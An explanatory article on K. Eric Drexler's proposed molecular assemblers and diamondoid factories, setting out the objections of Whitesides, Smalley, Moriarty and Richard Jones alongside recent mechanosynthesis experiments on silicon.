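# How nanoscientists and the National Research Council judged Drexler's molecular assemblers

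## What Drexler proposed and what "feasible" can mean

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed method of manufacturing in which machines would build objects by carrying reactive molecules, one or a few at a time, to chosen places on a growing structure. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published the idea in 1981, and in 1986 he named its central machine the assembler. Chemists ordinarily mix reactants in a liquid and wait for random collisions to bring them together. Drexler wanted a machine to bring them together instead, which he and his followers call mechanosynthesis. In the mature form of the scheme, the machines and many of their products would be diamondoid, meaning made of a stiff, diamond-like network of strong covalent bonds, mostly between carbon atoms. The parts would be measured in nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15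 nanometres apart.

The physical scientists who examined the scheme were mostly sceptical, though their reasons were not always consistent. The chemist George Whitesides and the physicist Philip Moriarty doubted the chemistry, the physicist Richard Jones doubted the machinery, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would perform. Some of the disagreement arose because the proposal changed substantially between 1981 and 2004, and some because "feasible" can mean different things.

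### From protein machines to a desktop factory

Drexler, then at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, set out the first version of his proposal in *Molecular engineering* (1981), a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Biochemists would first learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes. These proteins would join up in solution to form working machines, as the fifty-odd proteins of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, do in a test tube. Some of the machines would hold and position reactive molecules, and engineers would use them to build a second generation of machines from tougher materials. These could work without water, at extreme temperatures, and with molecules too reactive for ordinary synthesis.

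In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein folds, which looked like a serious obstacle. Drexler answered that an engineer needs to know less than a scientist. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ usable designs would remain. He argued that with so many possible designs, some must work, though he produced none of them. He and his allies argued this way for decades, and his critics came to find it maddening.

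Drexler introduced the assembler in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers that still circulates as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his picture of the machine, a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads an instruction tape and triggers the arm's movements. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material. Such a machine could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", and it could build more assemblers. That ability led to the "grey goo" scenario, in which runaway replicators consume the biosphere. Drexler expected these developments within ten to fifty years, so by 2036 at the latest.

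Drexler then made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). The book covers thermal displacement, placement errors, energy loss and radiation damage, then bearings, gears and a complete manufacturing system. The arm had grown to about 4 million atoms and was 100 nanometres long and 30 across. Drexler still sketched a minimal stand-alone assembler, but his main design was now a production line in which ten stages of progressively larger machinery would turn a solution of small organic molecules into a one-kilogram object in about an hour.

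In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Drexler summarised its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004): systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. This removed the need for microscopic free-living replicators but still allowed exponential growth, since a desktop factory able to make all its own parts can make a second factory. The 1992 design was supposed to do this in about an hour. The chemistry was also no easier, because a desktop factory needs the same reactions as a swarm of assemblers.

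By 2004, the word "nanotechnology" covered much more than what Drexler, who popularised it, had proposed. Jones complained in *Physics World* (2004) that most definitions included any technology that controls matter at 1 to 100 nanometres, even stain-resistant trousers. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which has coordinated US federal research since 2000, used the word in that broad sense. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed the field, it found more than $1.5 billion for the NNI in the 2015 federal budget but no focused effort toward Drexler's goal.

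### One step in the factory

A single operation begins when receptors that bind only one kind of small organic molecule take one from the feedstock solution and pass it inward. Other machinery fixes the molecule to a tool, which now carries a few reactive atoms at its tip. In Drexler's 1991 account, which Freitas and Merkle quote, the tool then travels up a tube inside the robot arm until clamps lock it in place. The arm leans over and presses the tip into a small hollow in the workpiece. Two atoms move across and bond there, and the pressure supplies energy if the reaction needs it. The arm then retracts the spent tool, receives a fresh one and moves over by a few atom-widths.

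Drexler estimated that an arm could perform about a million operations a second. An arm of 4 million atoms, placing two at a time, would therefore place as many atoms as it contains in two seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them all in an hour would take some 7 × 10¹⁵ arms. Several thousand arms fit in a cubic micrometre, so together they would fill roughly a cubic centimetre. In the 1992 design, however, "molecular mills" do most of this work, using belts and rollers to carry molecules past fixed tools, and the arms join the resulting blocks.

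Accuracy matters as much as speed. Two atoms either bond or they don't, so small misfits can't add up as they do in ordinary machining. But heat makes the arm vibrate, and a vibrating tip may deliver its atoms to the wrong site. Drexler calculated the rate of such errors as one in 10¹² in 1991, and possibly one in 10¹⁵ for his 1992 arm design. Neither rate could be measured because no such arm existed.

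Drexler chose diamond-like materials partly for their stiffness. Proteins are floppy, while diamond is about as stiff as any material. A tip on an elastic arm behaves like a weight on a spring, and heat makes it wander by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and s the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a wander of about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the distance between atoms. At 0.1 newtons per metre the wander is 0.2 nanometres, longer than a carbon–carbon bond, and the tip may as easily hit the neighbouring atom. In an abstract titled *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*, Drexler also cited predictability and stability, and preferred diamond-like materials containing many atoms other than carbon to pure diamond. Predictability matters a lot in a purely theoretical design, and a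 rigid mesh is easier to predict because it has one shape to calculate, while a protein chain has an astronomical number.

Proteins fold and bind to their partners in water without help, but machine parts made of diamond would need mechanosynthesis. The machines in *Nanosystems* therefore can't be built without a reliable set of reactions for making stiff hydrocarbons.

### The "universal assembler"

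In December 2004 Moriarty, who works on single-molecule manipulation at the University of Nottingham, discussed how much such a machine was supposed to be able to make. He was commenting on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines. He had used the phrase "universal assembler", and Drexler had objected. Drexler wrote that an advocate who used the phrase was describing the idea badly, and that a critic who used it was attacking a straw man, "a distortion of what I proposed in 1986".

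Moriarty thought this groundless and cited the book's section "Universal Assemblers". Drexler wrote there that assemblers would use as tools "almost any of the reactive molecules used by chemists" and would let us build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Moriarty also cited Merkle and Freitas, who had described molecular nanotechnology as a proposal to arrange elements from the entire periodic table.

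Drexler's allies Freitas and Merkle note that the phrase occurs only in that heading and nowhere in *Nanosystems*. Later in the 1986 book, Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

So Drexler is right that he never promised a machine that makes everything, but Moriarty has the stronger argument, because "almost anything" still commits Drexler to most of chemistry. Moriarty's examples include the phthalocyanines, flat molecules that come in copper, lead, tin and cobalt versions among others, and carbon cages with a metal atom inside. A reader of the 1986 chapter could fairly take Drexler to hold a position very close to the one Moriarty criticized, which makes it hard to call that position a straw man. Moriarty said he would have respected a plain admission that the passage was overheated.

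The dispute matters because it determines which proposal a criticism applies to. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that "atomically precise manufacturing", his newer name for the factory scheme, involves no universal assembler, and that he considers his analysis of the 1986 idea the more uncertain of the two. An argument that no single machine could master all of chemistry does not rule out a factory that builds diamondoid parts with a dozen well-tested reactions. Equally, such a factory cannot be assumed to deliver everything the 1986 book promised. The later version is sometimes ambitious too. Moriarty found Drexler assuming in *Nanosystems* that most reasonably stable structures, "diamondoid or not", could be made by mechanosynthesis.

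### The argument from biology

Drexler's main reason for confidence, in both 1981 and 1986, was that cells are full of molecular machines. A table in the 1981 paper pairs engineering components with molecular counterparts. It matches cables with collagen, motors with the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail, bearings with single chemical bonds, and numerical control with the genetic system. His main example is the ribosome, which builds proteins from instructions coded in RNA. These machines work despite the constant jostling caused by heat. Some cells copy DNA with fewer than one error in 10¹¹ operations, helped by enzymes that proofread the copy.

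This is decisive against critics who claim that molecular machines in general are impossible, because the ribosome is one. Early critics made that claim on the grounds of thermal noise or quantum effects and, as Freitas and Merkle recount, lost ground once someone pointed to the cell.

Drexler then argued that if evolution could do this with protein, engineers with better materials should be able to do much more. He said no organism had evolved an assembler because evolution proceeds by small changes and cannot shut life down to replace its old machinery, so life has stayed with protein. In his view, the absence of diamond machinery in nature is therefore no evidence about whether it is possible. Engineers had already improved on biology with alloy steel ten times stronger than bone, copper wires that carry signals a million times faster than nerves, and jets that outfly falcons, and he expected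 assemblers to be another such improvement.

That reply adequately answers the objection that nature has not produced such machines, but as a positive argument it is much weaker than the first half. Drexler said in 1981 that he was reasoning by close analogy and offered no mathematical proof, just as one can know that a zirconium clock is possible without designing it. But a zirconium clock works the same way as a brass one, whereas a diamondoid arm in a vacuum does not work like a ribosome, which is soft and wet and depends on Brownian motion, the random movement of small objects struck by surrounding molecules. The steel, wires and jets outperform biology at sizes where Brownian motion is negligible, so they are poor evidence about machines a hundred nanometres long. Jones, who called biology Drexler's most compelling argument, drew the opposite conclusion from it, because evolution has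 already fitted the cell's machinery to the physics of its scale. Drexler's premises therefore did not fully support his 1986 conclusion that assemblers "definitely are feasible".

### Four questions

People who ask whether the scheme is feasible may be asking any of these:

1. Does the proposal break physical law?
2. Can a machine carry out the individual reactions?
3. Would the finished machines work?
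4. Is there a path from present tools to a useful factory?

The critics who studied the details mostly agree that Drexler's proposal breaks no physical law. Jones wrote in *Physics World* that he did not think Drexler's approach fundamentally contradicts any, and Moriarty said much the same of *Nanosystems*. This concession is limited, because many things that physical law allows will never exist.

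Moriarty questions whether the reactions can be done reliably, with a tip delivering particular atoms to a particular site on a real surface time after time. Jones mainly doubts that the finished machines would work, because their surfaces might stick and their parts might shake too much to keep their tolerances, especially at room temperature and in contact with air or water. The two doubts are independent, since the gears could seize even if every reaction succeeded.

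The sides also disagree about what would count as an answer. Drexler needs only one possible design to be workable, so if a critic refutes one example, his side can choose another. Jones replied that each system tried and discarded takes the programme further from a machine that can make anything chemistry allows. He added that, for an experimenter, the details determine whether a theoretically possible result comes in ten years, in fifty, or never.

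Even supporters disagree about the path. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, another post on his blog, Jones noted that Drexler favours starting from soft, protein-like machinery, while Freitas and Merkle prefer a more direct route. The direct route relies on scanning probe microscopes, whose very sharp tips image surfaces and can sometimes move single atoms. Jones saw a "huge gap" between either plan and current technology. Jacob Rintamaki, a sympathetic reader who set out to repeat some of the key experiments, divided the path into five stages in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024) and considered only the first done: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and a first object large enough to see.

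## Can a machine place reactive atoms where it wants them?

George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard, thought it could not. *Scientific American* gave its September 2001 issue to nanotechnology, and most of his contribution, *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001), is an admiring account of the machinery inside cells. The case against the assembler takes up barely two paragraphs. Whitesides described the machine as a set of tiny pincers that pick single atoms out of their surroundings and set them down where they belong. He gave three reasons why this would fail:

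1. To handle an atom with any dexterity, the pincers should be smaller than the atom. But pincers consist of atoms, so they are larger.
2. A carbon atom bonds to almost everything, so it would stick to the pincers.
3. Atoms hold tightly to their neighbours. Pulling one out takes a lot of energy, which the machine must find, and putting it in place releases a lot, which the machine must get rid of as heat.

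He compared the job to building a watch from parts coated in strong glue, and concluded that to a chemist the assembler seems "unworkable".

He also asked how a free-moving nanomachine would get its power, how it would store and use information, and how it would copy itself when nobody knew how to build a self-replicating machine of any size. Freitas and Merkle dispute the last point, citing mechanical blocks from the 1950s and a LEGO machine from 2002 that could copy themselves, though both needed ready-made parts. His questions are fair ones about the stand-alone assembler of 1986, but they have much less force against a desktop factory, which can run on mains electricity and take its instructions from an ordinary computer.

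### Tools instead of pincers

The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted replies to Whitesides and to Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who had attacked the assembler in the same issue (Foresight Institute, *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*). Drexler defended his proposal again in 2003, in an exchange of letters with Smalley that Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*, a cover story for *Chemical & Engineering News*. He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules mechanically, without fingers that handle individual atoms.

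The reactive atoms are already bonded to the tool, so nothing has to grip them, which refutes the first premise. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, and a machine can fix one to a surface and carry the other on a single tip. They also point to the ribosome, which is neither too clumsy nor too sticky to work. But the ribosome makes only one kind of bond, so it proves little about whether a machine could build diamond.

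The second premise holds if it is restated to say that a tool bonded to its cargo must release it at the right moment. If the tool holds the carbon more tightly than the workpiece does, it will come away with the carbon still attached, or with a piece of the workpiece. Whether that happens depends on the particular bonds, so no general argument can settle it.

Whitesides's point about energy can be tested with numbers. Making a kilogram of diamond from free carbon atoms would release about 60 megajoules, more than burning a kilogram of petrol does. But nobody on Drexler's side proposes to set the atoms free. When a tool passes carbon to a workpiece, one bond forms as another breaks, and the two energies largely cancel. Suppose the raw material is acetylene, a gas whose molecules have two carbon and two hydrogen atoms:

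C₂H₂ → 2 C (diamond) + H₂, releasing about 223 kilojoules per mole

Making a kilogram of diamond takes about 42 moles of acetylene and releases roughly 9 megajoules of heat. If the 1992 factory made its kilogram in an hour, it would have to shed about 2.6 kilowatts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. Using free atoms instead would raise that to 17 kilowatts. A real machine would release more than these minimums, since a bond that stretches until it snaps turns some of the work into heat. Even so, cooling problems of this size are familiar and give no reason to call the machine unworkable.

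### Smalley's fingers and Jones's mountain pass

Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction involves five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across, which leaves no room for all the fingers needed to control them. His "sticky fingers" objection was that the manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom they carried, so the manipulator often could not release it in the right place.

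Drexler replied that the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours and don't need fingers to hold them. Smalley then restated his objection more abstractly. He wrote that a reaction has to follow a particular path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace", with a dimension for every way the atoms can move, and that a robot arm pushing two molecules together cannot steer the reaction along that path. He argued that this would usually produce the wrong reaction.

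In a 2004 blog post, *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, Jones argued that if Smalley were right, conventional chemistry would be impossible too. Nothing guides the molecules in an ordinary flask, yet chemists get respectable yields because the energy landscape usually has a simple shape. The starting materials sit in one deep valley and the products in another, with a pass between them, and molecules hardly ever climb the surrounding mountains. Holding one reactant on a surface and fixing the position of the other leaves them fewer ways to stray from that path.

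I find no good answer to that in Smalley's letters.

Smalley doubted that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably under mechanical control. Jones's argument doesn't refute this narrower claim, because it shows that such reactions can exist but not how many there are.

Jones also cited an experiment in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface by passing a tiny current through it, to join two molecules of iodobenzene on copper. They removed the iodine from each molecule, pushed the two remaining carbon rings together with the tip, and bonded them into a single molecule of biphenyl. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled out this sort of reaction. He cautioned that the team worked at about 20 kelvin (−253 °C), presumably to stop the molecules moving around, and that the reaction needed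 electrons from the tip as well as a push.

### Moriarty and the diamond tip

In 2004 Freitas proposed a way to make a tool for building diamond. Chris Phoenix asked Moriarty to expand on his criticisms of Drexler's programme, and Moriarty wanted to know how anyone would do the first experiment. Jones published their 56 pages of letters on Soft Machines in January 2005.

Freitas's tool was a small molecule carrying two carbon atoms. A microscope cannot pick up a bare molecule, so the tool needed a handle thousands of times larger. Freitas planned to set the molecule on a surface and grow a diamond crystal on it from hot gas, a standard industrial method. The crystal had to widen as it grew, forming an upside-down pyramid with the tool at its point. Phoenix had written that experimenters had already grown such handles on other molecules. Moriarty called this misleading at best, because the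 experimenters had grown diamond crystals from seed molecules, but no inverted pyramids. Jones thought that in all probability the crystal would not take the required shape.

Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second option, in which an experimenter could lower a broken microscope tip, with unsatisfied bonds on its surface, onto the tool molecule and pick it up. The bonds would form at random and the tool would be less stiff, but it would be good enough for experiments. Moriarty answered by quoting Freitas, who had called the result an inferior tool because the position, orientation and number of the attached molecules were "poorly controlled". To Moriarty, that suggested errors of at least an atom's width, which would be enough to make the procedure fail.

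Moriarty also thought the tips would get in each other's way. In one reaction in *Nanosystems*, a first tip bonds to a carbon atom to loosen its hydrogen, and a second tip, at right angles to the first and a few tenths of a nanometre away, pulls the hydrogen off. Moriarty noted that sharpened diamond tips typically had a radius of about 30 nanometres, and that even a 1-nanometre tip would be too wide. Hal Finney, a reader of the blog, objected that Drexler was describing the tools of a mature technology, which would be much better than anything made in 2005. Finney was right about what Drexler was describing, but the first tools would have to be made without that technology, and Moriarty pointed out that Drexler had listed this kind of vacuum chemistry as a possible first stage.

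Moriarty was most exasperated by the reply he kept getting when he questioned a particular step. When asked about the two-tip reaction, Drexler answered that there was nothing fundamental about it and another would do. Phoenix said the same of surfaces whose atoms rearrange themselves: "just choose a different surface". Jones summed up this approach as "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". Trying alternatives is a reasonable way to run an engineering project, and a factory that needs only a dozen reactions can discard hundreds, but this is not evidence that the dozen exist.

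Reliability was the other gap. Simulations by Freitas and Merkle's group suggested one of their tools might place a carbon pair correctly about 20% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten correct placements in a row is about one in ten million. Phoenix had suggested elsewhere that a factory would need spare parts and redundancy only above about 100 nanometres, and Moriarty asked on Soft Machines whether Phoenix was assuming the individual reactions were effectively error-free.

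The correspondence ended amicably, and Freitas and Moriarty agreed to work together on the basic science. Moriarty stressed that this was not an endorsement, and that reading *Nanosystems* more closely had strengthened his view. He first wanted to see someone take a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that nobody had managed this most basic step.

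### From silicon atoms to carbon chains

By then experimenters had moved single atoms by force alone. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed a tip into a cold silicon surface, pulled out one chosen atom and later filled a vacancy with another, without applying a voltage. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues drew small patterns at room temperature by swapping single tin and silicon atoms between a tip and a surface. Moriarty did not count an ordinary tip as a mechanosynthetic tool, because nobody chooses or knows exactly which atoms are at its end.

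His own programme at Nottingham, funded from 2008 by a British research-council fellowship, ran into the same difficulty. In 2011 his group used the chemical force from a tip at about 5 kelvin to reverse the tilt of pairs of silicon atoms. The group had controlled a bond mechanically and precisely, but the atoms stayed in their places. The following year it published a study of how the state of the tip affected its measurements on that surface.

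The clearest progress has come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose research team includes Freitas and Merkle. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the microscope's usual arrangement by scattering tool molecules over a flat silicon surface and making the moving probe the workpiece. The probe is a silicon pyramid whose top is clean and flat across tens of nanometres after heating to 1,200 °C.

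Each tool is a cage like the smallest fragment of diamond, with a germanium atom at one corner. It stands on three legs and holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. The upright molecules act as the sharp tips, so each one produces an image of the workpiece above it. The operator then:

1. removes the iodine with a voltage, which leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the top;
2. lines up that atom with the chosen site and sets the voltage to zero;
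3. brings the surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt, until a reaction occurs;
4. moves to a fresh molecule and uses it to inspect the result.

This arrangement avoids most of what Moriarty had objected to in 2004. The tool attaches itself by its legs and needs no diamond handle, and the operator can recognise and skip molecules that have landed badly. Only one tool meets the workpiece at a time, so it can't collide with a second tip. About twenty years later, Drexler's allies had found a "y" that worked on silicon.

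The first reaction removed hydrogen, using the reactive carbon group that Moriarty had described in 2005 as undemonstrated. The calculated energy barrier is about 1.2 electronvolts when the surfaces are far apart, but it disappears as they approach, so the hydrogen crosses even near absolute zero. The company then placed carbon in 2026. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used bare silicon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to mark each target.

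| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |
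| Place a carbon pair | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |

The results on bare silicon illustrate the stickiness problem. The carbon pair is bonded to germanium on the tool and forms a new bond to silicon on the workpiece. The calculated strengths of these bonds are almost identical, at 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts. The tool left its carbon behind only about half the time, and often tore out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues then made a tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium, which holds the pair more tightly. That tool removed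 a silicon atom every time. Chemists can therefore design a tool to control which bond breaks, but they have to do this separately for each reaction. Theory is only a rough guide. On the hydrogen-covered surface, the two bonds again had nearly equal calculated strengths, with the germanium bond slightly stronger, yet the germanium bond nearly always broke.

Cowie and colleagues placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X and built two four-carbon chains side by side. Of the 351 operations they counted, 24 failed, or about 7%. Multiplying the success rates for the four steps gives roughly a 70% chance of completing the pair of chains without a mistake. Drexler's calculations for his arm assumed at most one error in 10¹² operations. At his rate of a million operations a second, the arm would make at most one mistake about every twelve days, whereas a 7% error rate would produce 70,000 mistakes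 a second. All 163 attempts to remove silicon succeeded, but that result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. Blue and colleagues made a first kind of repair, using another tool to remove a stray silicon atom.

The process is also slow, because the operator takes a new image after every approach. Automation may help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that uses artificial intelligence to manipulate individual molecules. The need for cold may be harder to remove. All of the Ottawa results were obtained at or below 77 kelvin (−196 °C), and higher temperatures make both the tool and the workpiece move more.

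The longest carbon structure in this work is a chain of four atoms attached to silicon at both ends. Cowie and colleagues present three-dimensional carbon structures as a future use of the method. Nobody has yet built a three-dimensional diamondoid structure by mechanosynthesis. The Ottawa team has reported removing hydrogen from silicon, which holds it less tightly than diamond does.

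## Would rigid machines work at the nanoscale? Richard Jones's case for soft machines

Even a complete set of reliable reactions would only supply the parts of Drexler's machines, and Richard Jones doubted that the parts would run once assembled. Jones is a polymer physicist, and Physics World's *Blog life* lists him as senior nanotechnology adviser to one of Britain's research councils. In a comment reprinted in *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), he described his book *Soft Machines* (2004) as in essence a refutation of Drexler's argument from biology. He devoted little of the book to diamondoid machinery itself. The reviewer for American Scientist pictured him as a dinner host who smiles when the subject comes up, recommends a science fiction novel and moves on. Jones made most of his technical case in magazine articles, on his blog and at a debate in Nottingham in August 2005.

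### A submarine in the blood

In his 2004 Physics World article, Jones explained that at the nanoscale, in water at body temperature, viscosity matters far more than inertia, Brownian motion never stops, and surfaces stick to each other. These conditions are why a physicist finds it absurd when magazine illustrators show a tiny submarine clearing a blocked vein.

Take a sphere 100 nanometres across, swimming at 30 micrometres a second, about the pace of a bacterium. If its engine stopped, it would coast less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. Collisions with water molecules would also keep turning it around. A sphere of radius r loses its heading in a typical time of

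τ = 4πηr³ / kT

where η is the viscosity of the water. At 300 kelvin this comes to about 0.3 milliseconds, during which the submarine would advance 10 nanometres, a tenth of its own length. Steering it is hopeless. But the time grows with the cube of the radius, so a sphere 2 micrometres across keeps its heading for about two and a half seconds, which is why bacteria can swim somewhere. Freitas and Merkle describe their medical robots as microscale, and a robot of that size could steer. The argument sinks the submarine in the picture but not every machine in the blood.

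Cells use these conditions. In self-assembly, molecules have sticky patches in patterns that match only the right partners. Brownian motion knocks the molecules together in every possible way, and poor matches soon separate while good ones hold, so nothing has to carry the parts into place. Muscle relies on motor proteins, which change shape as the surrounding water molecules collide with them. Binding and splitting a fuel molecule changes which shape is most stable, so the random pushes add up to movement in one direction.

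Jones put this in terms of equations at Nottingham, according to the published transcript, *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005). A mechanical engineer designs with Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration. A molecule in water follows the Langevin equation:

m dv/dt = −γv + random force

Here v is the velocity and γ is the strength of the drag. The left-hand side is almost zero for something so light, so drag and random kicks determine how it moves. Soft machines can still be very efficient. Jones put the efficiency of ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, at more than 95%.

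Jones concluded that biology proves nanoscale machines are possible but proves nothing about rigid ones. John Storrs Hall, chief scientist of the simulation company Nanorex, disagreed. He told the audience that cats and dogs have no wheels, but bacteria have propellers and ATP synthase has a shaft and an electric motor, so the nanoscale must suit mechanical engineering rather well. Hall was right that the shaft carries torque, but it is made of protein and works in water, so it doesn't show whether a diamond shaft would work in a vacuum.

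Drexler raised a better objection, that life has never been able to try machines that work without water. This was a version of his 1986 point about the limits of evolution. In *Drexler responds*, Jones agreed that a machine can only be optimal for a particular environment. He did not rule out that Drexler's machines would work at 3 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum, though he found warm, wet conditions more interesting because of their relevance to medicine.

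Much less of Jones's argument applies to a factory of Drexler's kind, because it would work in a vacuum, where no water would drag on the parts or bombard them. If it ran at room temperature, though, its parts would still vibrate and their surfaces would still attract each other.

### Six challenges

In December 2005, Jones posted *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on his blog. He was tired of a debate in which many critics thought the proposals too silly to discuss, while supporters answered that *Nanosystems* had worked everything out. He named six weak points and suggested research on each that could begin at once.

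| Weak point | What Jones asked for |
|---|---|
| Small diamond parts may change shape | Quantum-chemical calculations for particular parts, then simulations in which bonds can break |
| Heat makes the parts and their mountings flex | Simulations of fairly complex machines at realistic temperatures, with the mountings free to shake |
| Friction may drain energy and heat the machine | A study of recent friction research, then simulations of simple driven mechanisms |
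| The motor exists only in outline | A design specified and tested atom by atom |
| Raw material must enter the vacuum without contaminants | A rigid valve or pump that admits one kind of molecule and completely excludes oxygen and water |
| No clear route leads there from present tools | Work with microscopists on mechanosynthesis, and a concrete plan for getting from soft machines to hard ones |

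Jones (2008) restated much of his case for a wider audience in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, an IEEE Spectrum article. Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that his points were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". Jones (2009) answered them line by line in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*.

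### Would the gears keep their shape?

A part a few nanometres across is largely surface, and surface atoms often rearrange because they have fewer neighbours than atoms inside. Drexler's side designed its gears with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has its usual number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. Jones called this an assumption, and a doubtful one for parts with strained bonds. A strained part can still be useful if it is metastable, meaning that it needs a large input of energy to change to a more stable shape. Someone has to calculate both the energy needed for that change and the energy available in a running machine.

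Freitas and Merkle answered that most nanodiamond does not turn to graphite if it is properly passivated, meaning that hydrogen or another element caps the spare bonds. Jones cited 2003 quantum simulations by Raty and colleagues, in which the surfaces of diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged spontaneously at low temperature. He wrote that the outcome would depend on size and shape, and that nobody would know it without doing the calculation or the experiment.

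Capping helps, and small capped diamondoid structures can be stable. A commenter in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2008 article, pointed to adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice covered in hydrogen. It melts at 270 °C and crystallises again without becoming graphite. The tool molecules in the Ottawa experiments contain the same type of cage. But adamantane is compact and has almost no strain, while a gear has teeth and a bearing has to bend into a ring. In 2005, Jones had said he expected trouble with shapes that depart from simple compact clusters.

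In 2006, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues published quantum calculations for a tool that would place carbon pairs on diamond. One of Jones's readers thought the paper nearly settled the matter. Jones welcomed it but said it dealt with a reaction, while he wanted to know whether the finished rotors and cogs would be stable.

### Vibration

Drexler had calculated how far heat makes a tip wander, and Jones accepted the method. A tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically wanders 0.02 nanometres. At any random instant, it has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being more than half a carbon–carbon bond length off towards a given neighbour.

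Jones considered this necessary but not obviously sufficient. *Nanosystems* applied the calculation to only one engineering design, and a complex mechanism has many springy parts resting on one another. If four parts, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, support one another in a chain, the stiffness of the whole falls to 2.5 newtons per metre and the wander doubles to 0.04 nanometres. The end of the chain is then half a bond length off about 3% of the time. An engineer could make the parts thicker, so the example shows only that adequate stiffness in one component does not guarantee it in the whole machine.

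According to Jones, Nanorex's simulations clearly showed the wobble but understated it, because the software held the structures still at fixed points and real mountings would shake too. The LessWrong commenter replied that scanning probe microscopes had positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. That is true, but those tips are attached to an instrument big enough to hold in the hand, so their precision is little evidence of how steady a mounting a few nanometres thick would be.

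### Friction

As machines shrink, their surface area grows relative to their volume, and micromachines often fail because their parts stick. Drexler's supporters expected to avoid this by using atomically perfect surfaces free of dirt. At Nottingham, Hall showed a simulated bearing that turned about a billion times a second and needed almost no torque once up to speed. He also showed a set of planetary gears that could be more than 90% efficient, although its shafts twisted and vibrated. He said some designs would overheat in milliseconds, while others looked well over 99% efficient.

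Hall also said such machines would have at least a million times the power density of ordinary ones. Even at 99% efficiency, each cubic centimetre would then give off ten thousand times as much heat as an ordinary machine of the same volume delivers in useful work. Running the machinery more slowly would reduce the heat, but it would also reduce the speed that made the factory attractive. Jones worried that local heating would also make the parts more likely to change shape.

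The evidence on friction is mixed. Jones wrote that the estimates in *Nanosystems* had turned out much too low where they could be compared directly, as with simulations Harrison and colleagues published in 1992. But David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, cited measurements of extremely low friction between nested carbon nanotubes. Freitas and Merkle cited superlubricity, in which friction nearly vanishes between two rigid crystals whose rows of atoms do not line up.

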